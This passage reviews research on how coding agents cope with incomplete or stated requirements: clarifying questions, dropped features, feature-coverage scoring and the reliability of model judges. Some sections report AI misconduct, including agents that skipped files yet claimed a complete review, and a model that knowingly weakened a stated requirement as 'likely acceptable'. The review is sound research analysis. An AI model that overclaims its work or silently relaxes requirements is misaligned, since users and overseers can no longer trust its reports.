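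In other cases, it hardly matters when the user states a requirement. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds 186 requirements to 100 existing coding tasks. The requirements come from simulated users, such as a shop owner who can't install software or a student who wants the repair explained. The user normally reveals them one after another as the work proceeds, and in that setup GPT-6 Luna satisfied both the original task and the user in 19% of cases. When the user stated all the added requirements in the first message, it did so in 20%.

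GPT-6 Luna completed 19% of the tasks with the added requirements and 45% without them. The gap is partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. They looked for ones that GPT-6 Luna could solve in their original form but failed once the user's requirements were added, so removing those requirements was almost certain to raise its score. GPT-6 Astra, which was not used to select the tasks, had the best score, at 48%. Many of the added requirements concern permissions, explanations or the handover, but few of GPT-6 Luna's failures came from these alone. Its program passed the original task's tests in 24% of cases, only five points more than the 19% in which it also satisfied the user.

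### Simulated clients

In all these experiments, a language model plays the client and has a list of the right answers. Real clients may not know the answer, may not have decided, or may take days to reply. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

A simulated client can also be wrong. Li and colleagues had a second model check every reply before the agent saw it. The second model flagged 561 of 4,418 replies for correction, and about 300 of those contained mistakes. After correction, about 58 were wrong, including some that had been right before. Without such a check, a benchmark may count the simulated client's mistakes as the agent's failures.

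The choice of client can change the result as much as the choice of agent. Peng and colleagues kept GLM-5.1 as the coding agent and changed only the model that played the client, giving each client the same records and instructions. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the client, the agent passed 40.7% of the test cases on the smaller projects. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it passed 27.4%, even though that client revealed more of the hidden constraints (75.2% against 64.4%). The paper doesn't establish why the client that revealed more led to worse programs.

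Models that help build a test may also have an advantage in it. GPT-6 Astra listed the requirements for the Upwork tasks and helped write the tests and the reference programs. Two people with industry experience checked the materials, but where a client's wording allowed two readings, the tests may still reflect GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-5.6 Luna served as the client, the checker and the judge, and was also one of the nine models tested. It may find its own replies easier to understand, which could partly explain why its questions closed more of the gap than GLM-5.3 Flash's did. The large gains from asking questions are more reliable because they come from comparing each model with itself.

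### Do agents ask when nobody tells them to?

Both large benchmarks include an instruction for the agent to clarify the request first, which most people don't add when they type a request. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that when the instructions didn't mention questions, models almost never asked any, even if the report lacked most of its detail.

They then gave agents a random mix of full and shortened reports with different instructions. The neutral version tells the agent it can ask if anything is unclear, and the strong version says that asking is critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked something in the first three turns:

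| Model | Neutral, shortened report | Neutral, full report | Strong, shortened report | Strong, full report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 responded to the strong instruction by asking more about the shortened reports without also asking unnecessary questions about the full ones. Llama 3.1 70B asked equally often whether or not information was missing. Qwen 3 Coder fixed bugs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 but never asked questions, so a model that is good at coding evidently won't always ask for missing information.

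Trinh and colleagues tested newer models on 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. The agents had a tool for asking a human and had to judge for themselves when to use it. Each task lacked three to five pieces of information, or stated them ambiguously or inconsistently, and the agent couldn't reasonably guess any of them. These are the results on the software tasks, where a task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeds:

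| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

Most of the drop from 67–85% to 1–9% follows from the design, because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If it resolves each of four gaps with a probability of 0.36, it has a 0.36⁴, or about 1.7%, chance of resolving all four in one attempt, and about a 5% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. The agents resolved only a quarter to a third of the gaps, which is more informative than the drop. Trinh and colleagues also discarded any task that models could often solve without asking, so the results don't show how often agents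 would need to ask in ordinary work.

An agent could resolve more gaps by asking about everything. To discourage this, Trinh and colleagues combine the last two columns in a score:

Ask-F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of questions that were relevant and *R* the share of gaps resolved. An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions, of which four are relevant, has *R* = 0.8 but *P* = 0.08, and scores only 0.145. When the researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters using rewards based on this score, it asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other, which suggests that the model had learned something general about when to ask.

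There is little evidence yet on the models of late 2026. In one run recorded by Huang and colleagues, GLM-5.3 received a task about filtering bank transactions, with no stated goal. It inspected the files, then asked what it should produce and what to do with the result. But a missing goal is easier to notice than a missing rule about overdrafts, because a request without the rule still seems complete.

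### Choosing better questions

Two recent methods try to improve on an agent's own judgement. *CONTRA* (2026) starts with possible questions, writes programs for different answers to each, and compares how the programs behave. If they behave differently, the question is worth asking. For the bank transfer, one question might be whether to refuse a payment when the balance is too small. The method can find this question worth asking even when all the model's first attempts would have allowed the overdraft, as long as the question is among those it starts with. On the problems from Fang and colleagues, *CONTRA* found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code or OpenHands did with the same model, and had a better balance between necessary and superfluous ones.

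*From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a tree of the decisions clients in a field usually need to make, so that it asks about them. The tree is built from existing requirement texts. For websites, the top level divides into interaction, content and style. The next level lists functions such as search and login, and the level below that lists details such as filters and sorting rules. If a client asks for a website that searches stocks and generates reports, the agent works through the relevant branches and skips those the client says are unnecessary.

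In 101 simulated interviews about websites, this approach uncovered up to 33% more of the clients' unstated requirements than earlier methods. An agent can use a map of common needs to remember to ask about login or sorting, but the map is less likely to contain a rule that only one company uses. The interviews ended before anyone wrote a program, so they don't show how many of the additional requirements the finished website would have met.

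## Requirements that are stated and still dropped

In the test built from Upwork jobs, GPT-6 Astra could correctly explain about two-thirds of the requirements that its programs then failed to meet. Stating every requirement evidently doesn't guarantee that the program will meet them all. Measuring the effect of an incomplete prompt therefore requires counting the missing features after a complete prompt too, because only the difference between the two counts can be due to the omission.

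### Twenty-five projects with feature lists

Shen, Peng and Owen (2026) provide such a count for whole applications in *Failure-Aware Enhancements for Large Language Model (LLM) Code Generation*. They chose 25 open-source projects, including bookshops, booking systems and a pharmacy manager, whose introductory files contain numbered lists of features. The lists had 3 to 31 features, or tasks, with an average of 13. They had GPT-5 rebuild each project from its requirements in two ways. With direct prompting, they asked for the complete code and prompted again only when the output was too long for one reply. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-5 analysed the requirements, designed the architecture and specified tests before writing any code.

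The researchers wrote a checklist for each project before they looked at the generated code. They then read the code and marked each task as complete, partial or missing. A partial task, such as a half-finished message queue, did not count as completed. They scored the original human-written projects too:

| Version | Tasks completed | Projects with every task completed | Prompts per project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
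| Direct prompting | 80.5% | 4 of 25 | 1.8 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 96.9% | 17 of 25 | 20.4 |
| Original project | 95.7% | 16 of 25 | – |

Both methods started from the same requirements, so missing information can't explain the 16-point gap between them. GPT-5 dropped a fifth of the features even with the full list, so a researcher who found the same loss with a shortened list couldn't attribute it to the shortening.

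It's less clear why the longer procedure works. It used about 11 times as many prompts, which gave the model more room to write, and that may matter more than the order of the steps. Twenty prompts without any planned order would make a better comparison.

The near tie with human programmers means little, because a score below 100% for an original project only shows that its feature list included something its code lacked. The researchers also didn't run any of the programs, since many needed databases, cloud accounts or other services, so a feature counted as "completed" may not work.

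### What was still missing

Step-by-step prompting left 19 tasks unfinished in eight projects. Shen and colleagues itemise eight of these tasks, from the six projects on which they compared three remedies:

- In self-critique, GPT-5 reviewed its own code for missing requirements and repaired it until it found no more.
- In the two-model method, GPT-5 wrote a detailed design and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code.
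- In the retrieval method, the model received official documentation and code from similar projects.

The table shows how many of the missing tasks each remedy recovered, as implied by the paper's percentages:

| Project | Missing or unfinished | Self-critique | Two models | Retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train tickets | Updating the administrator's profile | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
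| Shopping cart | Stock management and cart quantities | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Food delivery | Connection to a message queue | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Expense tracker | Currency service and translation | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Pharmacy | Patients managing their own medication | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Bookshop deployment | Server statistics and setup of virtual machines | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

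The generated code mostly compiled and followed the usual conventions, but it lacked whole features. Of the eight tasks, self-critique fixed all three whose gaps were visible in the code, but only one of the five that depended on knowledge from outside the program, such as how to configure a particular message queue.

Some of these failures are partly due to omissions in the prompt. The feature list for the food-delivery project included a message queue, but the model also needed to know how to set up the queue's routes and listeners, which the retrieved tutorials explained.

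The shopping cart is closer to the overdraft example. Its checkout let customers order more items than the shop had. GPT-5's design for the two-model method omitted the stock check, and the retrieved examples often assumed unlimited stock. GPT-5's review of its own code found no check that `cart.quantity < product.stock`. Taken literally, that condition would refuse a customer who wants to buy the last item.

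Six projects are too few to rank the remedies, and the differences in completion weren't statistically significant. The two methods that recovered the most also involved a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers excluded the two projects with the other 11 unfinished tasks because the failures there seemed to repeat the same patterns. The published averages imply that these two had completed only about 82% of their tasks, so the comparison omits the worst results.

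### Requirements lost before the code

A model's written reasoning can show whether it dropped a requirement before it began to code. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, had 21 people assess the reasoning of six models on 100 Python tasks. For each of the 600 pieces of reasoning, they calculated

completeness = requirements addressed / total requirements

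In the paper's worked example, the program must generate a random string within given length limits, use only certain letters, measure the string's similarity to another, and return the results as a tuple (a fixed group of values). The reasoning covers the first three requirements but not the tuple. The paper scores this as 4/5, although its text lists only four requirements.

The main finding is that 44.5% of tasks had completeness problems. The paper also describes this figure as a share of all the problems found, but its other percentages add up only if the figure is a share of the 600 pieces of reasoning, or 267 cases. In 193 of these, the reasoning missed an edge case, often one that the prompt didn't mention. For example, annotators faulted a plan for correlating scores with grades because it didn't consider missing columns. In the other 74, about 12% of the 600, the reasoning broke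 off early or overlooked something in the prompt. So the 44.5% mostly concerns requirements that a model would have had to infer.

In one of the clearer cases of a model dropping a stated requirement, the task was to double the numbers in a data file, including numbers embedded in longer strings. The model planned to double only strings that consisted entirely of a number.

Complete reasoning is also a weak predictor of a correct program. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the highest average completeness (0.994), but o3-mini (0.977) solved more of the tasks.

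A model sometimes drops a stated requirement after considering a design that would meet it. In one task from Wang and Zhang (2026), *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, a function had to repair the failed fields of a record "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that already worked. DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered the correct design, which applied new data only to the failed fields. It then chose one that could overwrite the others, and wrote that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The program failed two of 69 tests.

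Wang and Zhang asked agents to report such decisions before coding, and sorted the reasons given on the 113 DeepSWE tasks:

| Reason for departing from the requirement | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It can be read another way | 36 | 77 |
| Some of the cases it covers won't arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |

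These numbers probably overstate the problem, since they include cases where the agent hadn't yet decided, and nobody checked whether the final code broke each requirement.

Reviewing its work against a list of requirements didn't help GPT-5.6 Luna, which solved 44.25% of the tasks with or without the review. Wang and Zhang think that an agent that has accepted its own reading of a requirement will accept it again. They instead pose as the people who wrote the task and ask the agent where the description might need to change. In the next message, they admit the pretence and tell the agent that the task stands as written and that it should check each departure against the description. This raised the score to 50.2%. When they compared asking with and without the pretence, the scores were 49.6% and 43.4%, but each comes from one run and the difference is seven tasks.

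### Functions that exist in name only

In larger programs, a model can also create a component and leave it empty. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the requirements for 61 Python projects, along with diagrams that named every class and function and described what each should do. One generated class for autonomous navigation had methods for calculating a direction, moving, and detecting arrival, but each contained only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing.

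Other programs left out the main feature requested. One request was for a tool to audit the text and metadata in a database, but the generated program could only create, delete and tidy up collections of data. Another program lacked the function `directory_to_markdown` but included three functions that nobody had requested. Two of them were called `generate_markdown_structure` and `write_markdown_file`, so the program may have had the missing function's behaviour under different names. Li and colleagues describe these errors but don't count them.

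They do measure both how often components are present and how often the code passes its tests. GPT-4o, writing one file at a time, produced 91% of the required components on average over four classes of project size, but passed only 16% of the tests. The models are old, and newer ones would surely pass more. Still, the gap between components present and tests passed is a reason for caution about the 96.9% from the 25 projects, because Shen and colleagues counted features by reading the code.

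Dividing the work helped here too. The six models produced an average of 64% of the components when they wrote the whole project at once and 83% when they wrote it file by file. Test results improved much less, from 14% to 16%.

### Can models notice an absence?

A final check would catch most dropped features if models could reliably spot what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this ability by removing about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. A model then saw the original and shortened versions together and had to list the missing lines.

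The F1 score combines the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of its answers that were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71.2%. On code changes, no model scored above 40.0%. Three of the models did far better at finding added lines, scoring about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier pieces of text when it produces the next one. A model can attend to an added line but not to a deleted one, because the deleted line is no longer in the text. To test this, they put a marker in each gap, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on code rose from 35.7% to 64.9%. The result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a marker also shows where each gap is, which would make the task easier for a person too.

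There is little direct evidence on newer models. In June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash was still first on the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*. A current coding agent could probably solve the benchmark's task by running a standard program that compares two files.

Recent models still skip parts of harder tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, its final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. This was not a programming task, and the agents may have known about the gaps without reporting them. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on an agent's claim that it has covered every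 requirement.

The test with deleted lines is most relevant to requirements that the prompt states. A model that checks its program against the prompt has both texts available, as it does with the two versions of the poem, although comparing an English sentence with code is harder than comparing two copies of a text. If the user never wrote the requirement down, the model can't find the omission by comparison and has to know the requirement from elsewhere.

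Markers can't help in that situation either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check AI-written clinical notes, points out that anyone who could place the marker would already know the answer. In that study, 32.2% of suspected wrong doses survived a verification step, compared with 6.1% of suspected omissions. An automated search for better instructions produced a prompt that had the judge list what it should look for, so each possible absence became something to check. A programmer can do the same with stated requirements, though GPT-5.6 Luna's results show that a list doesn't help much if the model interprets an item too generously.

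### What a longer list costs

A more detailed prompt leaves the model less to guess, but it also adds requirements that the model can drop. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, measured this on 500 MBPP problems by adding one to six style rules, such as a maximum line length or a licence notice. As the number of rules grew, the ten models they tested followed all of them less often, but the share of programs that passed the functional tests stayed fairly stable.

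Some of that decline is simple arithmetic, as in the Upwork test. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time follows all six only 74% of the time, even if the rules don't interfere with one another. A long prompt causes further harm only if it also makes the model less likely to meet each requirement, as happened in *What Prompts Don't Say*.

There is less evidence of such a drop for code. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested combinations of instructions about format, persona and urgency on a stricter version of HumanEval. GPT-4.1's scores varied by less than 7 points across combinations, while GPT-4o's ranged from 75.0% to 87.8%, but none of the instructions asked for a feature. In a hardware study, models of very different strength overlooked details in long descriptions about equally often, but the study didn't vary the length of the descriptions.

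Models also drop some requirements more often than others. *SWE-Gate* (2026) checked whether patches that fixed a reported fault also met constraints that a code reviewer had stated. When the constraint was to handle more than the immediate failure, the three stronger models' working patches met it only 46–63% of the time. When it was to clean up resources such as open files, they met it 54–63% of the time.

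An agent can also drop a stated requirement while working on others. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), 19 of 91 successful repairs left another stated requirement unmet. The program had never met some of these requirements, and later edits had broken others.

The same benchmark shows that agents do much better with early information about later requirements, even if they don't use all of it. When an agent had this information in advance, its early program passed the corresponding check in 44 of 179 cases. When the information came only later, the early program passed in 1 of 956 cases.

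*What Prompts Don't Say* reports compliance of 98.7% with one requirement and 85.0% for GPT-4o with 19, which allows a rough estimate of when another requirement is worth stating. If compliance falls in a straight line between those points, a model meets about 15.4 of 18 stated requirements and 16.2 of 19. Stating the nineteenth therefore adds about 0.7 of a requirement, after subtracting the harm to the others. Leaving it out would be better only if the model met it unprompted more than about 70% of the time. The data come from tasks other than writing code. The estimate also treats all requirements as equally important, which they rarely are; a bank, for example, would accept a few badly formatted log entries to get a working overdraft check.

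## What each way of measuring omissions can show

The experiments on incomplete prompts use several different scores, and a program can fail on one while doing well on another. Suppose a bank needs a small transfer service with ten requirements, but its prompt states only the first seven. The model returns this program:

| | Requirement | Stated? | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Move the money from one account to the other | Yes | Yes |
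| 2 | Refuse a transfer larger than the balance | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Refuse zero and negative amounts | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Log every transfer | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Show the sender the new balance | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Email the recipient | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Limit each customer to 1,000 euros a day | Yes | No |
| 8 | Let only an account's owner send money from it | No | Yes |
| 9 | Keep balances correct when two transfers overlap | No | No |
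| 10 | Write the log in the bank's own format | No | No |

With a test for each requirement, four measures give four results:

| Measure | Score | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All-or-nothing testing | 0 | Does the program meet every tested requirement? |
| Feature coverage | 7/10 = 70% | How much of what the bank needs is there? |
| Coverage of stated requirements | 6/7 = 86% | How well did the model follow the prompt? |
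| Coverage of unstated requirements | 1/3 = 33% | How much did the model fill in by itself? |

Feature coverage gives credit for partial work, but a program that met all seven stated requirements and none of the others would also score 70%. That program would have followed its prompt perfectly, whereas this one dropped the daily limit. The last two scores are needed to tell them apart.

### Isolating the effect of the prompt

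The gap between 86% and 33% doesn't measure the effect of stating a requirement, because the two groups contain different requirements. Overlapping transfers are harder to handle than displaying a balance, and the model might have got them wrong even if the prompt had mentioned them. To isolate the effect, a researcher has to keep the task and tests the same and generate many programs from each of two prompts, one with seven requirements and one with all ten. The averages might look like this:

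| Prompt | Met, of the first seven | Met, of the last three | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States seven | 6.2 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| States all ten | 5.9 | 2.6 | 8.5 |

In this invented case, the omission led the model to meet 1.7 fewer of the last three requirements (2.6 − 0.9). But it met 0.3 more of the first seven with the shorter prompt, so the net loss is 1.4 requirements.

One program per prompt isn't enough, because a model can return quite different programs for the same text. In *L2MAC* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2023), a system based on GPT-4 built an online chat app ten times. The programs implemented 59.4% of the requested features on average, with a 95% confidence interval of ±25.9 points. This interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so narrowing it to ±5 points would take more than 200. Constraint deletion experiments usually spread their runs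 over many tasks instead, which gives a steadier average but little information about any single task.

### Absent or wrongly built

A failed test doesn't show whether a feature is absent or wrongly built. Suppose the test for the daily limit of 1,000 euros sends 600 euros twice on the same day, and a program passes only if it refuses the second transfer. A program with no limit fails, and so does one that compares each transfer with 1,000 euros instead of adding up the day's transfers. Sending 1,200 euros at once would distinguish them, since only the second program would refuse, but the test writer would have to foresee that mistake.

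Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) build the distinction into their tests in *Asuka-Bench*. A coding agent receives a vague request for a website, such as a shop with a product list, a cart and user accounts, and a second agent checks the result in a browser. Of the 784 checks, 129 test only whether something is present, such as a search bar. Another 492 test whether features work, and 163 test how they handle unusual or invalid input. The second agent skips any check that depends on a failed one. A missing search bar therefore fails the presence check, while a search bar that finds the wrong products passes it and fails a later check. Presence checks are less useful for a rule like the daily limit, which has no visible element to look for.

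Having a model read the code doesn't always show whether something was left out. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether correct and faulty programs met their requirements. One faulty function counts the digits of a number with a loop that should stop at 0 but stops at 12, so it would count only three digits in 12345. The reviewing model noticed the wrong result but blamed missing logic, though only a value was wrong. When the models correctly rejected a program, GPT-4o judged that their explanations described the symptom correctly at least 91% of the time but the type of fault only 38–75% of the time.

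### Counting features

Holt and colleagues found all-or-nothing scores uninformative for large programs, because most contain bugs. They introduced an early form of feature coverage, called Features %, to measure how many of the expected features worked. GPT-4 received a numbered list of features and all the code, and returned how many of the features were fully implemented. For an app that shortens web addresses, *L2MAC* averaged 91.6% and GPT-4 alone 53.6%.

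The paper's worked example shows how such a judge can go wrong. GPT-4 marked 15 of 17 features as present in one program, including the ability of users to set an expiry time for a link. The function that creates links accepts an expiry time, but the code that handles users' requests never passes one to it, so every link expires after 15 minutes.

Two software engineers also counted the features in programs from three systems. Their figures were lower than GPT-4's in eight of nine comparisons, and 12 points lower on average. Holt and colleagues emphasise the 0.976 correlation between the two sets of figures, but a judge can rank systems well and still count too many features. On the social media app, GPT-4 ranked the two weaker systems in the opposite order to the engineers. The table describes three runs, but GPT-4's figures are identical to the averages from the main experiment, which had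 ten runs, so the engineers and GPT-4 may not have judged the same programs.

Hand-written tests were a difficult alternative because they assume function names and a structure that the generated apps often didn't share. GPT-4 had to adapt the tests to each program, so the results still depended partly on a model.

As in the Upwork test, coverage can be much higher than the completion rate. After three rounds of feedback in the website experiment, GPT-5.4 had passed 90.1% of the checks, weighted by difficulty, but had completed only 52% of the projects. Each project had about 16 checks, so if the failures had been spread randomly, only about a fifth of the projects would have been complete. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain projects.

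### Manuals, specifications and user stories

Morimoto and Haraguchi (2025), in *A Study on the Improvement of Code Generation Quality*, used a similar ratio to compare three kinds of document: product documentation, which explains how to use an app; a requirement specification; and user stories, which describe what users want to achieve. The generated code consisted of tests, not applications. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each kind of document about an existing discussion app and wrote tests that operate it as a user would. The paper's tables list 14 functions:

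| Document | Tests written | Functions covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product documentation | 53 | 12 of 14 |
| Requirement specification | 60 | 9 of 14 |
| User stories | 66 | 6 of 14 |

User stories led to the most tests but the lowest coverage, so many of those tests presumably covered the same functions. Only the product documentation led to tests for logging out and for deleting a user. It may have mentioned functions that the other documents left out, in which case the content mattered more than the type of document. The researchers wrote the product documentation for the experiment, which used one app and one model. Since the app already existed, the results don't show which document would help a model build the most complete app.

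### How reliable are model judges?

Newer models are better judges than GPT-4 was in 2023, especially when they check one requirement at a time. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models the full record of a coding agent's work and asked whether the agent had met a given requirement. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met requirements that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet requirements that it marks as unmet.

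GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%, close to the human average of 90.5%. Some of the requirements concerned the agent's conduct or tool use. No model scored above 87.1% on the requirements about the requested outcome, which come closest to measuring whether features are present.

The judges sometimes accepted partial work as complete and sometimes added conditions that weren't in the requirement. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 too lenient. When a judge had to assess four or five requirements at once, every model tested did worse on the coding tasks, often by more than ten points. Holt and colleagues had GPT-4 assess the whole list at once. Taking a majority vote over three to five answers helped, but more votes added little.

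These errors distort feature coverage in a predictable way. If *c* is the true coverage, *a* the share of met requirements that the judge recognises, and *b* the share of unmet ones it recognises, then on average

measured coverage = *a* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*)

With *a* and *b* both at 0.9, a true coverage of 70% is measured as 0.63 + 0.03, or 66%. Differences between two prompts shrink by the factor *a* + *b* − 1, here 0.8. In the invented comparison of the two prompts, the measured loss would be about 11 points instead of 14. The judge's errors therefore make an omission look less harmful than it is, provided those errors are equally common for both prompts. For this reason, the judge should check every program against the same list of ten requirements, never against the prompt that produced it.

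Asking a judge for its reasons can make it less accurate. In Jin and Chen's experiment, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs when it had to answer only yes or no. It rejected 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it had to suggest a correction as well. Across all five models, 14.1% of the explanations for wrong rejections relied on a requirement that the task didn't state. A user may want some of these requirements, since "correct" here means that the program matches the benchmark's reference.

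Jin and Chen lowered the average rate of wrong rejections on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3% by running both the original program and the judge's proposed correction. But the procedure uses the benchmark's own tests, which someone relying on a judge may not have.

The list of requirements can also be wrong or incomplete. In *RepoMAS* (2026), which releases a task's requirements to agents in stages, independent reviewers accepted 477 of 500 listed requirements as valid. They judged the list sufficiently complete for 90% of the tasks they examined.

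### Hidden tests and hidden requirements

The model had no way of knowing the right log format for the transfer service, so a test of that format would measure luck, and it would be unfair to mark the service down for failing it. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for tests like this in *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark with 652 pairs of features. In the usual setup, two agents each add one feature to the same project, and they succeed only if both features pass their tests.

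Du and colleagues argue that a benchmark may hide its tests but must state its requirements. If a description asks for support for the data formats JSON and CSV, a hidden test may use any valid JSON file, but it must not require YAML, a format the description never mentions. The tests for one *CooperBench* feature have this fault, which affects three pairs. Another description names a setting `compress`, while the tests call it `compression`. A third description asks for error handling, but the tests accept only the unpublished message "Editing failed".

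The September 2026 audit excluded 183 pairs. Of these, 111 had definite defects, and most of the others had descriptions with several reasonable readings. The published totals imply that three earlier agent systems each still passed 23 or 24 of the 111 defective pairs. These systems may have guessed well, or their models may have remembered the original open-source projects.

Excluding pairs also changed the ranking. On all the pairs with an official result for both systems, Du and colleagues' system, Relic, scored 63.0% and the best earlier system scored 63.5%. Without the pairs that had definite defects, the scores were 71.6% and 70.7%, and without all 183 pairs they were 79.1% and 74.4%. Many of the defects are easy to confirm from the descriptions and tests, but the ambiguous cases require judgement. Since the researchers did the audit while evaluating Relic, someone else should repeat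 it.

Read strictly, their rule would also exclude an overdraft test for a one-sentence transfer request, even though most programmers would expect the code to check for overdrafts. The rule works better combined with Yao and colleagues' test of whether most models infer the requirement. If most models would infer the owner check and the need to handle overlapping transfers, only the log format is excluded from the example. The service's feature coverage then rises to 7/9, or 78%, but its all-or-nothing score is still 0.

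Some requirements are impossible to meet. In one *CooperBench* pair, the first feature must keep a file read-only when saving it under a new name, while the second must make sure the new file is writable. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of formally verified software, lets agents submit a machine-checked proof that no program can satisfy a specification. The benchmark's curators can then correct the specification instead of counting a failure. Such a proof requires a specification in formal logic, which ordinary prompts don't provide.

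### Choosing a measure

Measuring feature coverage takes more time and money than running tests because a person or model has to judge every requirement. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), three people spent a combined 86.5 hours checking the results of AI development tasks, which would cost about $1,300 at $15 an hour. A judging agent that could search the files took two hours and cost about $31, while a plain model took 11 minutes and cost about $30. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), there were 55 tasks with 365 requirements, and the judging agent agreed with people about 90% of the time, compared with 60–70% for plain model judges. For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, professional annotators took about an hour per task to check a judge's verdicts.

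| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-or-nothing hidden tests | Whether a program meets every tested requirement | How many it fails, and anything the tests don't cover | Low once the tests exist |
| Feature coverage, judged by people | The share of required features present | Whether the prompt caused the gaps | High, up to an hour or more per task |
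| Feature coverage, judged by a model | The same share, less accurately | Some features that exist in the code but don't work | About $30 for 55 tasks in 2024 |
| Complete and incomplete prompts compared | The effect of leaving a requirement out | Omissions that the researcher didn't think to test | Many runs with each prompt |
| Presence checks before function checks | Whether a feature is absent or wrongly built | Rules with no visible element | Several checks per feature |
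| Extra tests for programs that passed | Violations that the official tests overlooked | Requirements nobody thought to test | A new test for each requirement |
| Grouping sampled programs by behaviour | Disagreement between the programs | A wrong guess that they all share | Often ten or more programs per prompt, but no list of requirements |
| Testing understanding and code separately | Requirements that the model can explain but its program fails | Whether the model considered them while coding | Two runs and a judge |
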